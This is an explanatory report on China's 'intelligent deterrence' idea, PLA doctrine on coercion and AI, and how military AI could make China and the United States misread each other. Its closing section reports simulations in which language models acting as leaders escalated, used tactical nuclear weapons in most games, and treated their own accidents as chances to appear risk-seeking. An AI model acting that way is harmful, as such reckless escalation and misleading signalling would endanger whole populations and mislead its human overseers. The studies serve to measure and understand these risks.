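# Intelligent deterrence (zhineng weishe) and the risk of miscalculation between China and the United States

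## What is intelligent deterrence, and is it Chinese doctrine?

Intelligent deterrence (智能威慑, *zhineng weishe*, also translated "smart deterrence") is the idea that China can deter or coerce an opponent with military capabilities built on artificial intelligence (AI). These include swarms of drones, software that speeds up command, and influence campaigns that language models help write and target. The intended opponent is usually the United States, and the most likely setting is a crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims.

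"Intelligent deterrence" combines two older ideas of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *Weishe* (威慑) is usually translated as "deterrence", although it also covers forcing an opponent to act. Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's name for building AI into its forces. Both terms are well established in official Chinese writing, but the combined phrase is much less documented, and its known public use traces back to one civilian scholar. Whether the phrase is doctrine matters because a threat works only if the opponent understands it correctly. A misreading can lead to miscalculation, which is a decision to fight or escalate based on a false belief about the other side's intentions, strength or resolve.

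### Weishe

The fullest open account of weishe is the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020), part of a textbook that senior officers use to study strategy. It defines strategic deterrence as a form of military struggle in which a state with real military power displays its strength and its resolve to use it. The display is meant to influence the opponent's psychology and decision-making, so that the opponent gives way rather than face consequences that outweigh any gain or that it cannot bear.

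In the textbook, weishe has two functions, to stop an opponent from doing something and to make an opponent do something. Both aim at submission. Western strategists call the first deterrence and the second compellence. Rice (2025), in *Understanding Weishe*, compares the Chinese term to the American strategist Thomas Schelling's broad notion of coercion, and leaves it untranslated to avoid importing the narrower English meaning. An English reader who learns that China wants a stronger "deterrent" will think of a force that protects the status quo, but the Chinese word also allows for a force that changes it.

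Weishe also continues after fighting starts. The textbook lists eight methods, beginning with creating an atmosphere of war and displaying advanced weapons. Next come exercises, troop movements, higher readiness, information attacks and the closing of sea or air space, and the last is a small warning strike on an isolated target. A "surgical" strike during a local war also counts as weishe.

For any of this to work, the university's writers require three elements:

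- **Strength.** Military power is the core, with economic, technological and political power around it. Deterrence without strength is a bluff.
- **Determination.** An opponent who doubts the will to use force will doubt the threat.
- **Transmission of information.** The opponent must receive the message in time and understand it correctly.

They add that deterrence also requires both sides to weigh losses in a similar way, which no amount of strength can ensure. Deterrence tends to fail against a leader who will fight to the death regardless of the losses.

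The textbook then singles out five types of deterrence as important for China. The third, "spatial" deterrence in the published English translation, refers to outer space.

| Type | What carries the threat | Mention of AI in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Nuclear weapons and the resolve to retaliate with them | None |
| Conventional | Non-nuclear forces, especially precise high-technology weapons | None |
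| Space | Satellites, and the means to jam or destroy an opponent's | "Intelligentized" conditions, as a setting in which space power counts for more |
| Information | Attacks on computer networks and the services that depend on them | None |
| People's war | Mobilization of the whole population | AI, along with information technology, as a source of new vigour |

AI deterrence is not on the list. Almost the only other relevant passages in the chapter are one more mention of intelligentized conditions, in advice on using the internet and new media to carry messages, and a description of drones as jammers that can simulate a large force on the move.

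The list can grow, however. The university's writers observe that types of deterrence multiply as technology develops, and the history supports this. In Rice's account, Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping relied on nuclear weapons and people's war, Jiang Zemin pressed for a credible conventional force, and space and information deterrence were added under Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. Rice expects the two newest types to expand as the PLA adopts AI. If so, AI would enlarge existing types of weishe without requiring a sixth.

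### Intelligentization

In 2020, Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission that commands the PLA, summed up the PLA's modernization as three steps: mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, explains how each step builds on the one before. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization collects data from those weapons and links them together. This produces more data than people can handle, so intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

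The October 2022 report to the Communist Party's 20th National Congress, an official text of the highest rank, addressed both deterrence and AI in one sentence. It called on the PLA to "build a strong strategic weishe force system" and to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". The two demands stand side by side in a list, together with others on new types of forces and on information networks, and nothing in the wording makes the unmanned forces part of the deterrent system. The navy's newspaper later ran a series, including *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), to explain the demand for unmanned forces to sailors.

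Analysts disagree even about how settled the concept of intelligentization is. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, judged that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan, and that the theorists who wrote about it most vividly did not speak with authority. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, holds that the 2020 textbook had already made it the dominant model of future war. The answer depends largely on how far a university textbook binds the PLA. If Mayer is right, it is more significant that the textbook's chapter on deterrence barely mentions AI, since the book gives AI such a large role in warfighting.

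### The origin of the term

In January 2023, Amber Wang's *Call for PLA to use AI for 'smart deterrence' against US*, in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, described an article in the journal *Cross-Strait Taiwan Studies* by Ni Yongjie, deputy director of the Shanghai Institute of Taiwan Studies. Ni urged the PLA to use AI, along with cloud computing, big data, cyber operations and unmanned equipment, to deter both American interference and supporters of Taiwanese independence. Ni also wrote that the PLA was already studying the concept of smart deterrence.

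Much of Ni's proposal does not need AI. Ni wanted regular drills across the median line of the Taiwan Strait, close to the island's territorial waters, and practice in cutting off its transport. According to Asia Times, a regional news site, Ni also wanted similar exercises in the South China Sea, along with economic, legal, psychological and cyber pressure, such as a halt to imports of Taiwanese farm produce. The site, rather than Ni, interpreted smart deterrence as a way to influence Taiwanese society and wear down its will to resist.

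Ni is a civilian who studies Taiwan, so the remark about the PLA is second-hand. Web searches in Chinese and English turn up no PLA text that uses 智能威慑 or the variant 智能化威慑 ("intelligentized deterrence"). This is only weak evidence that no such text exists, because Wang and colleagues found that many of the journals in which PLA researchers publish do not make their full texts available online, and sensitive subjects may stay in internal publications. Ni may well be right that somebody in the PLA was studying the idea, but nobody can show from open sources that the PLA has adopted it.

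The closest thing to a PLA discussion of intelligent deterrence under another name appeared on 21 January 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, and devotes a section to whether it could become the "ultimate deterrent", a weapon so powerful that nobody can use it. Rong and Hu both work at the PLA's National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Despite the writers' credentials and the official outlet, the essay consists largely of questions and is sceptical about AGI as a deterrent. Its English translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing.

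Some years earlier, the civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) argued in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance") that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers and leaves nuclear deterrence undisturbed. Other Chinese analysts, who fear for the country's nuclear forces, do not share this view. Jia and Wang see AI as a tool that improves the forces China already has, which fits the 2020 textbook better than the idea of a separate AI deterrent does.

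### How AI is meant to deter

No publicly available Chinese text applies the textbook's three elements to AI one by one. The relevant points are spread across different writings, and some of the connections between them are inferences.

Strength has the firmest support. Jia and Wang argue that AI makes each unit more capable and each unmanned unit cheaper, and that such units can form a decentralized network that survives losses and observes, decides and acts faster. A force with these advantages, they reason, is a better conventional deterrent. PLA interest in the components is well documented. As early as 2017, China Brief's *Swarms at War* described plans for drone swarms that would overwhelm the defences of high-value targets by sheer numbers. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found *PLA Daily* writers who imagined challenging a superior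 navy with groups of unmanned craft that would control the deep sea and attack surface fleets from below. An American carrier group is the obvious target, though it is an inference that the ability to sink such a fleet would deter it.

Command matters as much as weapons in intelligent deterrence. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, counted 40 articles on AI in military decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons. Some of the writers expect AI's role to grow in three phases. It first helps commanders learn from past wars, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally runs the process from planning into combat. This is meant to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. But Wang and colleagues, who reviewed material up to July 2025, found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up the decision cycle or coordinates many machines,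 and no concrete application or published result.

The case for determination is thinner. The argument would be that a state that can send machines risks fewer of its own people, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. PLA-affiliated scholars do argue something like this, but about the United States. In a 2024 article quoted by Wang and colleagues, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warn that once a "hegemonic country" deploys autonomous weapons widely, less will hold it back from intervening in other regions. Applying this argument to China is an inference. It is also open to doubt, because an opponent may still wonder whether a government that puts only machines in danger would be willing to lose soldiers.

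Rong and Hu see a different problem in deciding who gives the order to fire. They argue that intelligent weapons lose much of their deterrent effect if people keep that authority, but if people hand it over, machines decide who lives and dies. They do not choose between the two options.

The textbook recommends transmitting deterrent signals through parades, weapons tests and live fire, and China has followed this advice with its AI forces. Before the parade of 3 September 2025, state media announced that the equipment on show would be highly intelligentized, and *PLA Daily* drew attention to the "unmanned intelligent forces" taking part. According to Wang and colleagues, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, gave three examples of intelligentization at the parade. Only one of them, unmanned combat systems, would worry a foreign military planner. The other two were computer simulation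 to rehearse the marching and AI to register and monitor the equipment.

China could also use AI to deliver deterrent messages. Takagi describes proposals in *PLA Daily* to profile a target population much as advertisers profile customers, and to use language models to gauge public opinion and produce disinformation. The textbook partly connects these ideas to deterrence, since it makes the opponent's mind the target and lists the internet among the channels. The rest of the connection is speculation by Asia Times. Disinformation could also weaken deterrence, because a deterrent message has to be believed, and a government that floods an opponent's media with falsehoods gives that opponent reason to discount its serious statements. However, the same textbook also recommends keeping opponents guessing.

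Software is harder to display than hardware. When a country tests a missile, foreign radars and satellites can measure how far it flew and where it landed. When a drone rolls past a reviewing stand, onlookers can see its size and perhaps guess its range, but it looks the same whether its software is excellent or useless. A staged demonstration proves little, because the quality of an AI system shows in unrehearsed conditions. A fuller demonstration carries a risk, since an opponent who learns how a system recognizes targets also learns how to fool it. These points are inferences from how the technology works, but Chinese and foreign writers supply part of the reasoning. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, notes that AI's "black box" character makes it difficult for either side to evaluate how the other's systems reach decisions or what they will do. Rong and Hu add that with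 so little practical experience of AGI in war, it is easy to overestimate what an adversary has.

The deterring side may benefit when an opponent overestimates its capability, but it cannot rely on this, because an opponent who cannot measure the capability may just as easily dismiss it. The textbook's third element also requires a message that the opponent understands correctly.

### The PLA's doubts about its own AI

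Chinese officers and defence researchers have questioned military AI in print for years. An article on PLA Daily's theory page (2020) warned that algorithms remain fragile when an enemy poisons their data, and that the AI systems of several armies on one battlefield could clash in ways that multiply accidents. It also warned that human supervision could weaken or vanish, from tactics up to strategy. The article predicted that armies would press on regardless, because no great power dares to fall behind. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gathered 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defence experts described the obstacles to developing and deploying military AI.

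The doubts persisted as enthusiasm grew. Takagi read about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, of which 132 dealt with intelligentization. Many of the writers worried about data, because machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data, whereas the plentiful information that armies gather from reconnaissance and intercepted messages is unlabelled and mixed with enemy deception. Others feared that unmanned weapons would slip out of control, or that operations would move too fast for political leaders and unintentionally widen a war. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the risks and is betting on AI anyway. It is doing so because it believes that larger models will bring a qualitative change, and with it new forms of warfare in which many of today's problems no longer matter.

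Wang and colleagues found similar worries in more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Researchers lacked data on underwater environments and complex air combat. They worried about hidden backdoors, models that generate false information, and "information cocoons" in which an officer sees only what the system presents. They also doubted whether officers understood AI well enough to question it. That doubt follows a long-standing PLA complaint that some officers cannot judge a situation, grasp a superior's intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises.

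The two studies differ on one point, unintended escalation. Takagi found discussion of it, while Wang and colleagues found very little. Their sources probably explain much of the difference. Takagi read a newspaper's pages on military theory, where writers cover a wide range of subjects. The RAND team relied heavily on technical journals, whose contributors write about sensors and algorithms. The team also acknowledges that the PLA may discuss such sensitive topics only in classified or internal journals.

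The most persistent theme is human command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published since 2018. The number that gave a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. AI coverage as a whole grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Because the counts come from keyword searches, they measure how often the newspaper repeats a formula, not what officers believe. But the formula is official, and it is hard to reconcile with intelligent deterrence, because in Rong and Hu's view, keeping the decision in human hands deprives intelligent weapons of much of their power to deter.

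It also assumes that commanders can be trusted. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remained. Lim sees both the purges and the turn to AI as responses to Xi's distrust of his generals. If so, pressure to let machines do more of the commanding may come from the top of the PLA, even though its newspaper repeatedly says this will never happen.

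## How could AI lead China and the United States to misread each other?

Analysts describe four main ways AI could make the two governments misread each other. It could make military signals more ambiguous, leave leaders less time to interpret those signals, give leaders bad advice that they trust too much, and make a government fear for its nuclear forces. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organization in Washington, presented an early version of this list to a commission of the US Congress in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024).

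These are mostly arguments about what could happen. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz points out that armed forces have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems, so nobody has the evidence to measure its effect. He also thinks many of the warnings assume the worst about how governments will respond to uncertainty.

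### Ambiguous signals

The PLA National Defense University textbook gives conflicting advice on signaling. Its chapter on weishe tells officers to state China's aims, the line the opponent must not cross, the consequences of crossing it, and what the opponent would gain by backing down. But the same chapter recommends exercises that leave the opponent unsure whether it is watching routine training, a diplomatic gesture or the start of real operations, and troop movements that mix the real with the fake. It also says forces should be ready to switch from deterrence to combat at any time, but warns against doing so blindly or in haste.

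In theory the two kinds of advice are compatible, because China could be clear about what would lead to war and vague about when and how it would strike. But in a crisis, an American commander who sees ships gathering near Taiwan needs to know whether an attack has begun, and a deliberately confusing exercise conceals this.

The information attacks the textbook describes are even harder to interpret. Their targets include the opponent's command networks, early-warning radars, communications satellites and missile defences. An army preparing a real surprise attack would attack much the same targets. The victim would also lose some of the sensors it needs to tell a warning from an invasion.

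AI makes it harder to tell what a machine's behaviour means. Stokes notes that a drone may have a great deal of autonomy or none. Suppose a Chinese drone turns sharply towards an American destroyer. A commander may have ordered the turn as a threat, the software may have chosen it to get a better view, or a sensor may have failed. The destroyer's captain could mistake a fault for a threat and open fire, or dismiss a real threat as a fault. Stokes warns of both accidents and inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step that it does not consider escalatory but the other side does. Leaders may also send drones where they would hesitate to send people, which would make such encounters more common.

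The same problem arises in computer networks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official talks. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, they say, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The textbook had already noted that information attacks are hard to trace and easily spread beyond the intended target.

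Doubt about a machine's behaviour could also calm a crisis. A government that can blame a fault can back down without humiliation, and its opponent has a reason not to retaliate. But this works only if the opponent believes the explanation, which would be hard to check. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US military AI on China–US strategic stability"), argue that military AI is harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because it can run on ordinary computing infrastructure and changes quickly. They add that even with full access, inspectors may not understand how a system's training data and parameters shape what it does.

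### Less time to decide

Armed forces have a strong reason to want speed. Jia and Wang argue that if one side observes, decides and acts much faster than the other, the slower side's forces eventually stop working as a system. Human judgement is already slower than sensors and data links, which creates pressure to let software take over more of the work.

Chinese researchers believe that the United States is moving quickly in this direction. Ding and Jiang cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that worked with the US military and cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a review by Chris Buckley of the *New York Times*, who read more than 100 recent Chinese studies. In one of them, two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science estimated that AI could shorten American nuclear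 decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

The 90-second figure is a Chinese estimate of how quickly the United States could decide, and no American test supports it. It could still affect Chinese planning. An officer who expects the enemy to decide that quickly will want a response ready in advance, and may not wait for a second report or a telephone call. Gestures of restraint would also become less useful, because a ship takes hours to withdraw and the other side needs time to notice.

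Faster software could also give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so if computers analyse the radar data in one minute instead of ten, leaders gain nine minutes to think. Ding and Jiang warn that American AI will rush decisions, yet they recommend that China use AI to improve its own warning and command systems because this would allow more time for decisions and reduce misjudgement. If they are right about China, the same should hold for the United States. The danger depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check the warning or to strike sooner.

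### Faulty advice and misplaced trust

American policy requires a human decision before any use of nuclear weapons. Ding and Jiang doubt this is enough, because the person decides under extreme pressure, based on what the software presents. They point to Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed targets in Gaza. Its operators said they did little more than approve its choices and treated its output as if it were a human decision.

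Ding and Jiang also expect such software to make mistakes in a nuclear crisis. It would have little relevant data to learn from. Some military sites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so the software might mistake a conventional strike for an attack on the nuclear force. An enemy could feed it false radar signals. Developers who regard the other country as hostile could build that assumption into the design.

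A made-up example shows how such errors work. Suppose a warning system monitors one indicator, such as a sudden movement of fuel and ammunition to the coast. When the other side's forces become active, they are preparing an attack 5% of the time and holding a drill 95% of the time. The indicator appears in 90% of attack preparations and 20% of drills. Out of 1,000 cases, it would therefore appear in 45 of the 50 attack preparations and 190 of the 950 drills. When the indicator appears, the chance of an attack is 45 out of 235, or 19%.

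Now suppose the other side makes its drills look like attacks, as the textbook advises, so that 60% of drills show the indicator. False alarms rise from 190 to 570, and only 45 of the 615 alarms, or 7%, are real. But a system that learned from the old drills still reports 19%, more than twice the correct figure.

Other mistakes can have larger effects. The designers might assume a more hostile opponent and start from a 20% chance of attack. Or the system might receive the indicator from two sensors and treat the two reports as independent evidence when both rely on the same data.

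| Case | Correct chance of attack | Chance the system reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drills, no mistakes | 19% | 19% |
| Drills that look like attacks, old drill data | 7% | 19% |
| Ordinary drills, starting chance of 20% instead of 5% | 19% | 53% |
| Ordinary drills, same evidence counted twice | 19% | 52% |

Retraining the system on the new drills would correct the second case. But once drills routinely resemble attacks, the indicator is weak evidence, and the system would report the same 7% before a real attack.

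AI could lead China's early-warning system to count the same evidence twice. The US Department of Defense judged in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles, so that it can launch a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. A common safeguard against false alarms is "dual phenomenology", which requires two kinds of sensor, based on different physical principles, to detect the attack separately. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Chinese interest in merging sensor data and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones could both undermine this safeguard. If software combines the radar and satellite data before anyone examines them separately, one software error can corrupt both.

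The best-known false alarm happened in 1983, before modern AI, when a Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Horowitz notes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine.

But Horowitz expects excessive trust in AI to be temporary. When a technology is new, users often overrate it and stop looking for errors. Later they may trust it less than it deserves, until their expectations match its performance. This pattern is plausible for tools that people use every day, but it is less reassuring for nuclear warning, because operators almost never see their system perform in a real attack. They learn mainly from tests and from an opponent's drills, and the opponent may have designed those drills to mislead them. Too little trust is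 also dangerous, since an operator might dismiss a true warning.

How far China will rely on such systems is uncertain. In a 2021 study that Stokes cites, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET analysed 343 PLA equipment contracts and found seven areas of AI investment, including command and control and automated target recognition. Stokes nevertheless expects Beijing to hesitate to use AI for strategic decisions, because the technology is immature and the Communist Party insists on tight political control. The distrust of generals that Lim attributes to Xi could instead make Beijing more willing to use it.

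### Fear for the second strike

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate (a second-strike capability). According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, China first protected these forces by keeping the number of its weapons secret, so that no attacker could be confident of destroying them all. As American detection improved, secrecy was no longer enough, and China developed missiles carried by mobile launchers and submarines. The United States then improved its ability to detect Chinese nuclear submarines in the South China Sea.

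AI could make mobile missile launchers and submarines easier to find by searching huge quantities of satellite images and other sensor data for traces of them. In 2024 Stokes called this use of AI "still only theoretical" but possibly feasible in the medium term.

Chinese experts worried about China's nuclear forces before AI became prominent. In *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, Kaufman and Waidelich (2023) reviewed about four dozen Chinese-language publications, mostly from 2017 to 2022, for the American research organization CNA. The Chinese writers described an "asymmetric" form of strategic stability, in which the United States has far more nuclear weapons but neither side has much reason to strike first, because neither can prevent the other from retaliating. The writers feared that new technology would upset this balance by weakening China's second strike and giving an advantage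 to whoever attacks first. They also feared it would make it harder to tell which side had escalated.

Kaufman and Waidelich's summary highlights new technologies, namely precision weapons, missile defence, and cyber and space capabilities, but not AI. AI is central to the studies that Buckley reviewed in 2026, but this does not prove that Chinese fears have grown, because Buckley was looking for writing about AI. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing warned as early as 2019 that AI could undermine China's nuclear deterrent. A separate Jamestown Foundation analysis describes AI as adding to an older Chinese fear of "non-nuclear strategic weapons", such as precise conventional missiles that could destroy nuclear ones.

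Ding and Jiang give the most detailed account of the fear that advances in AI could together tempt Washington to strike first. They argue that AI would make American bombers and missiles more effective, and that better surveillance would expose Chinese launch sites and submarines. Improved missile defences would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived. The argument is coherent, but the evidence for its most important step, that surveillance would expose Chinese forces, is thin. One of their examples is a team at the University of Missouri that trained software to find suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. Fixed sites are much easier to find than submarines or launchers that move and hide.

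Jia and Wang think that AI does not disturb nuclear deterrence, and that it changes battles and campaigns without directly affecting strategy. AI helps each side destroy the other's most important conventional assets, such as airfields, command centres and radar stations, but does little to protect them. China and the United States could therefore cripple each other's conventional forces, which gives both a reason to avoid war.

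Part of this disagreement is technical, because nobody has shown publicly that AI can track enough launchers and submarines to make a first strike attractive. In 2020, Jia and Wang could describe AI as a tool for tasks with clear boundaries and rules. That description no longer fits the most capable systems, but even they need sensors that can detect submarines.

The other part concerns whether a conventional war would stay conventional. Jia and Wang argue that the vulnerability of targets such as command centres and radar stations keeps the peace. If some of these also serve China's nuclear forces, as Ding and Jiang's warning about shared sites implies, China could mistake an American strike meant to win a conventional battle for the first step of a nuclear attack. The mutual vulnerability that Jia and Wang find reassuring could then lead to nuclear escalation.

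Horowitz offers a different reason for calm. States confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have little need to take risks with AI, such as letting machines speed up a nuclear response. This is more reassuring about the United States than about China. CNAS (2025) suggests that China, with its much smaller arsenal, may not yet believe it could absorb an American first strike and still retaliate. By Horowitz's reasoning, that doubt would make China more likely to use AI dangerously.

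China's nuclear expansion could reduce that fear. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. According to Stanciuc, it has also built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. The United States has around 1,800 deployed warheads.

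But the expansion can itself be misread. Zhang (2026) observes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that many people in Washington see it as a sprint towards parity with the United States. Chinese sources suggest instead that the size of the force has always followed the leadership's view of who the main adversary is. None of the publications that Kaufman and Waidelich reviewed called for China to match the American arsenal. If Washington nevertheless responds with better missile defences and surveillance, it will strengthen the fear that may have helped cause the expansion.

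In wartime that fear could have far worse results. CNAS describes a scenario in which Beijing fires a nuclear weapon over open water to show its resolve and halt American operations. The explosion might lead Washington to destroy China's remaining nuclear forces before Beijing could use them. This could happen without AI, but Beijing would have more reason to act early if it believed that American software was about to find its missiles.

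## What do wargames and experiments show?

No one has yet observed a crisis between China and the United States in which both rely on military AI, so researchers use wargames and experiments instead. In wargames, people play commanders or leaders in a simulated conflict. Other studies have language models play the leaders, or use survey experiments to test how people respond to AI advice and automated threats. Some of the feared misreadings do occur in these simulations, but how often they would occur in a real crisis is still unknown.

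### Games with human players

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. Players signaled resolve and commitment through the autonomy settings they chose for their systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Giving machines more freedom to act resembles raising the readiness of forces, which the PLA textbook lists among its methods of weishe. But an opponent cannot see how much freedom the machines have, so in a real crisis the commander would have to announce the change and convince the opponent it was real. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

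A single wargame can reveal a route to war that planners have overlooked, but not how likely that route is or whether the same players would have escalated without autonomous systems.

Players can misread each other without AI. In a US–China simulation dated July 2014, whose record the U.S. Department of Defense later released, the Chinese side moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. The American side took this for a show of resolve and sent missile submarines to sea. China then sent its own missile submarines into the Bohai Sea as a deliberate signal, but the Americans received no intelligence about the move. Better surveillance might have alerted them to the submarines, but it would not have prevented the earlier mistake, because they saw the missiles move and misunderstood why.

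In a later game, reported in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. An American carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia vessels, and each team first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained. The president then used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Some teams next faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others a China that wanted to preserve the status quo.

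China's behaviour affected what the experts chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. With only 48 teams, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but the result gives little support to the hope that officials will be noticeably more careful with an unreliable weapon.

The researchers told every team that the weapon had not worked as intended, and China's response came from a script, so the game did not test whether China would recognize the misfire as an accident.

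Other games about Taiwan focus more on military usefulness than on misreading. In *Aquatic Tiger*, Garlauskas (2026) reports that long-range underwater drones could help the United States with pre-conflict surveillance, mine warfare, and swarming attacks at chokepoints. The drones were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait, and Garlauskas judges them useful but not decisive. Chinese drones would face the same waters, which is a reason for caution about the underwater drone attacks on fleets that *PLA Daily* writers imagine.

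### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play through a crisis hundreds of times in a few hours. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose daily from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers scored these actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

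All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. The rate was 7% for GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

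Small changes to the set-up can alter such results considerably, as Elbaum and Panter found in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they instructed it to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Lowering its "temperature", which controls how random its output is, reduced the score by up to 48%. Any officer could make these changes, but an officer who wanted bolder advice could also push the model the other way.

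Lamparth and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with human experts in their Taiwan game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled them less. Describing all the simulated players on a team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. An officer who used such a model to predict how a particular Chinese leader would react might therefore get much the same answer for any leader.

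Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and built opportunities for misreading into the game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War, in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match that intention. The software occasionally simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more aggressive one, and informed only the side whose action had changed.

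At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate escalation. In several games, the model's written reasoning described its own accident as a chance to appear more willing to take risks rather than a reason to back down. Of these studies, this one simulates ambiguous signals most directly, but it tests language models rather than people.

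Payne also found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. The deadlines also differed from the time pressure that analysts fear in a real crisis. They gave the game a known end, at which GPT-5.2 might lose, but did not reduce the time it had to work out each move.

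The rules of the game may have caused much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had models play out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, setting their own goals and writing their own moves. The models avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the matter. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the way the model chooses its moves.

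*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used real countries instead of invented ones and included Chinese models. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about crisis escalation. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state to choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The researchers asked every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

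In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, but nuclear use in fewer than 2%. They recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, with China just below the United Kingdom. These differences may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

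The developer's nationality did not predict the advice. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, chose nuclear options most often, but a third, ERNIE, chose them least. The answers were also unstable, which an officer who asked only once would not see. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

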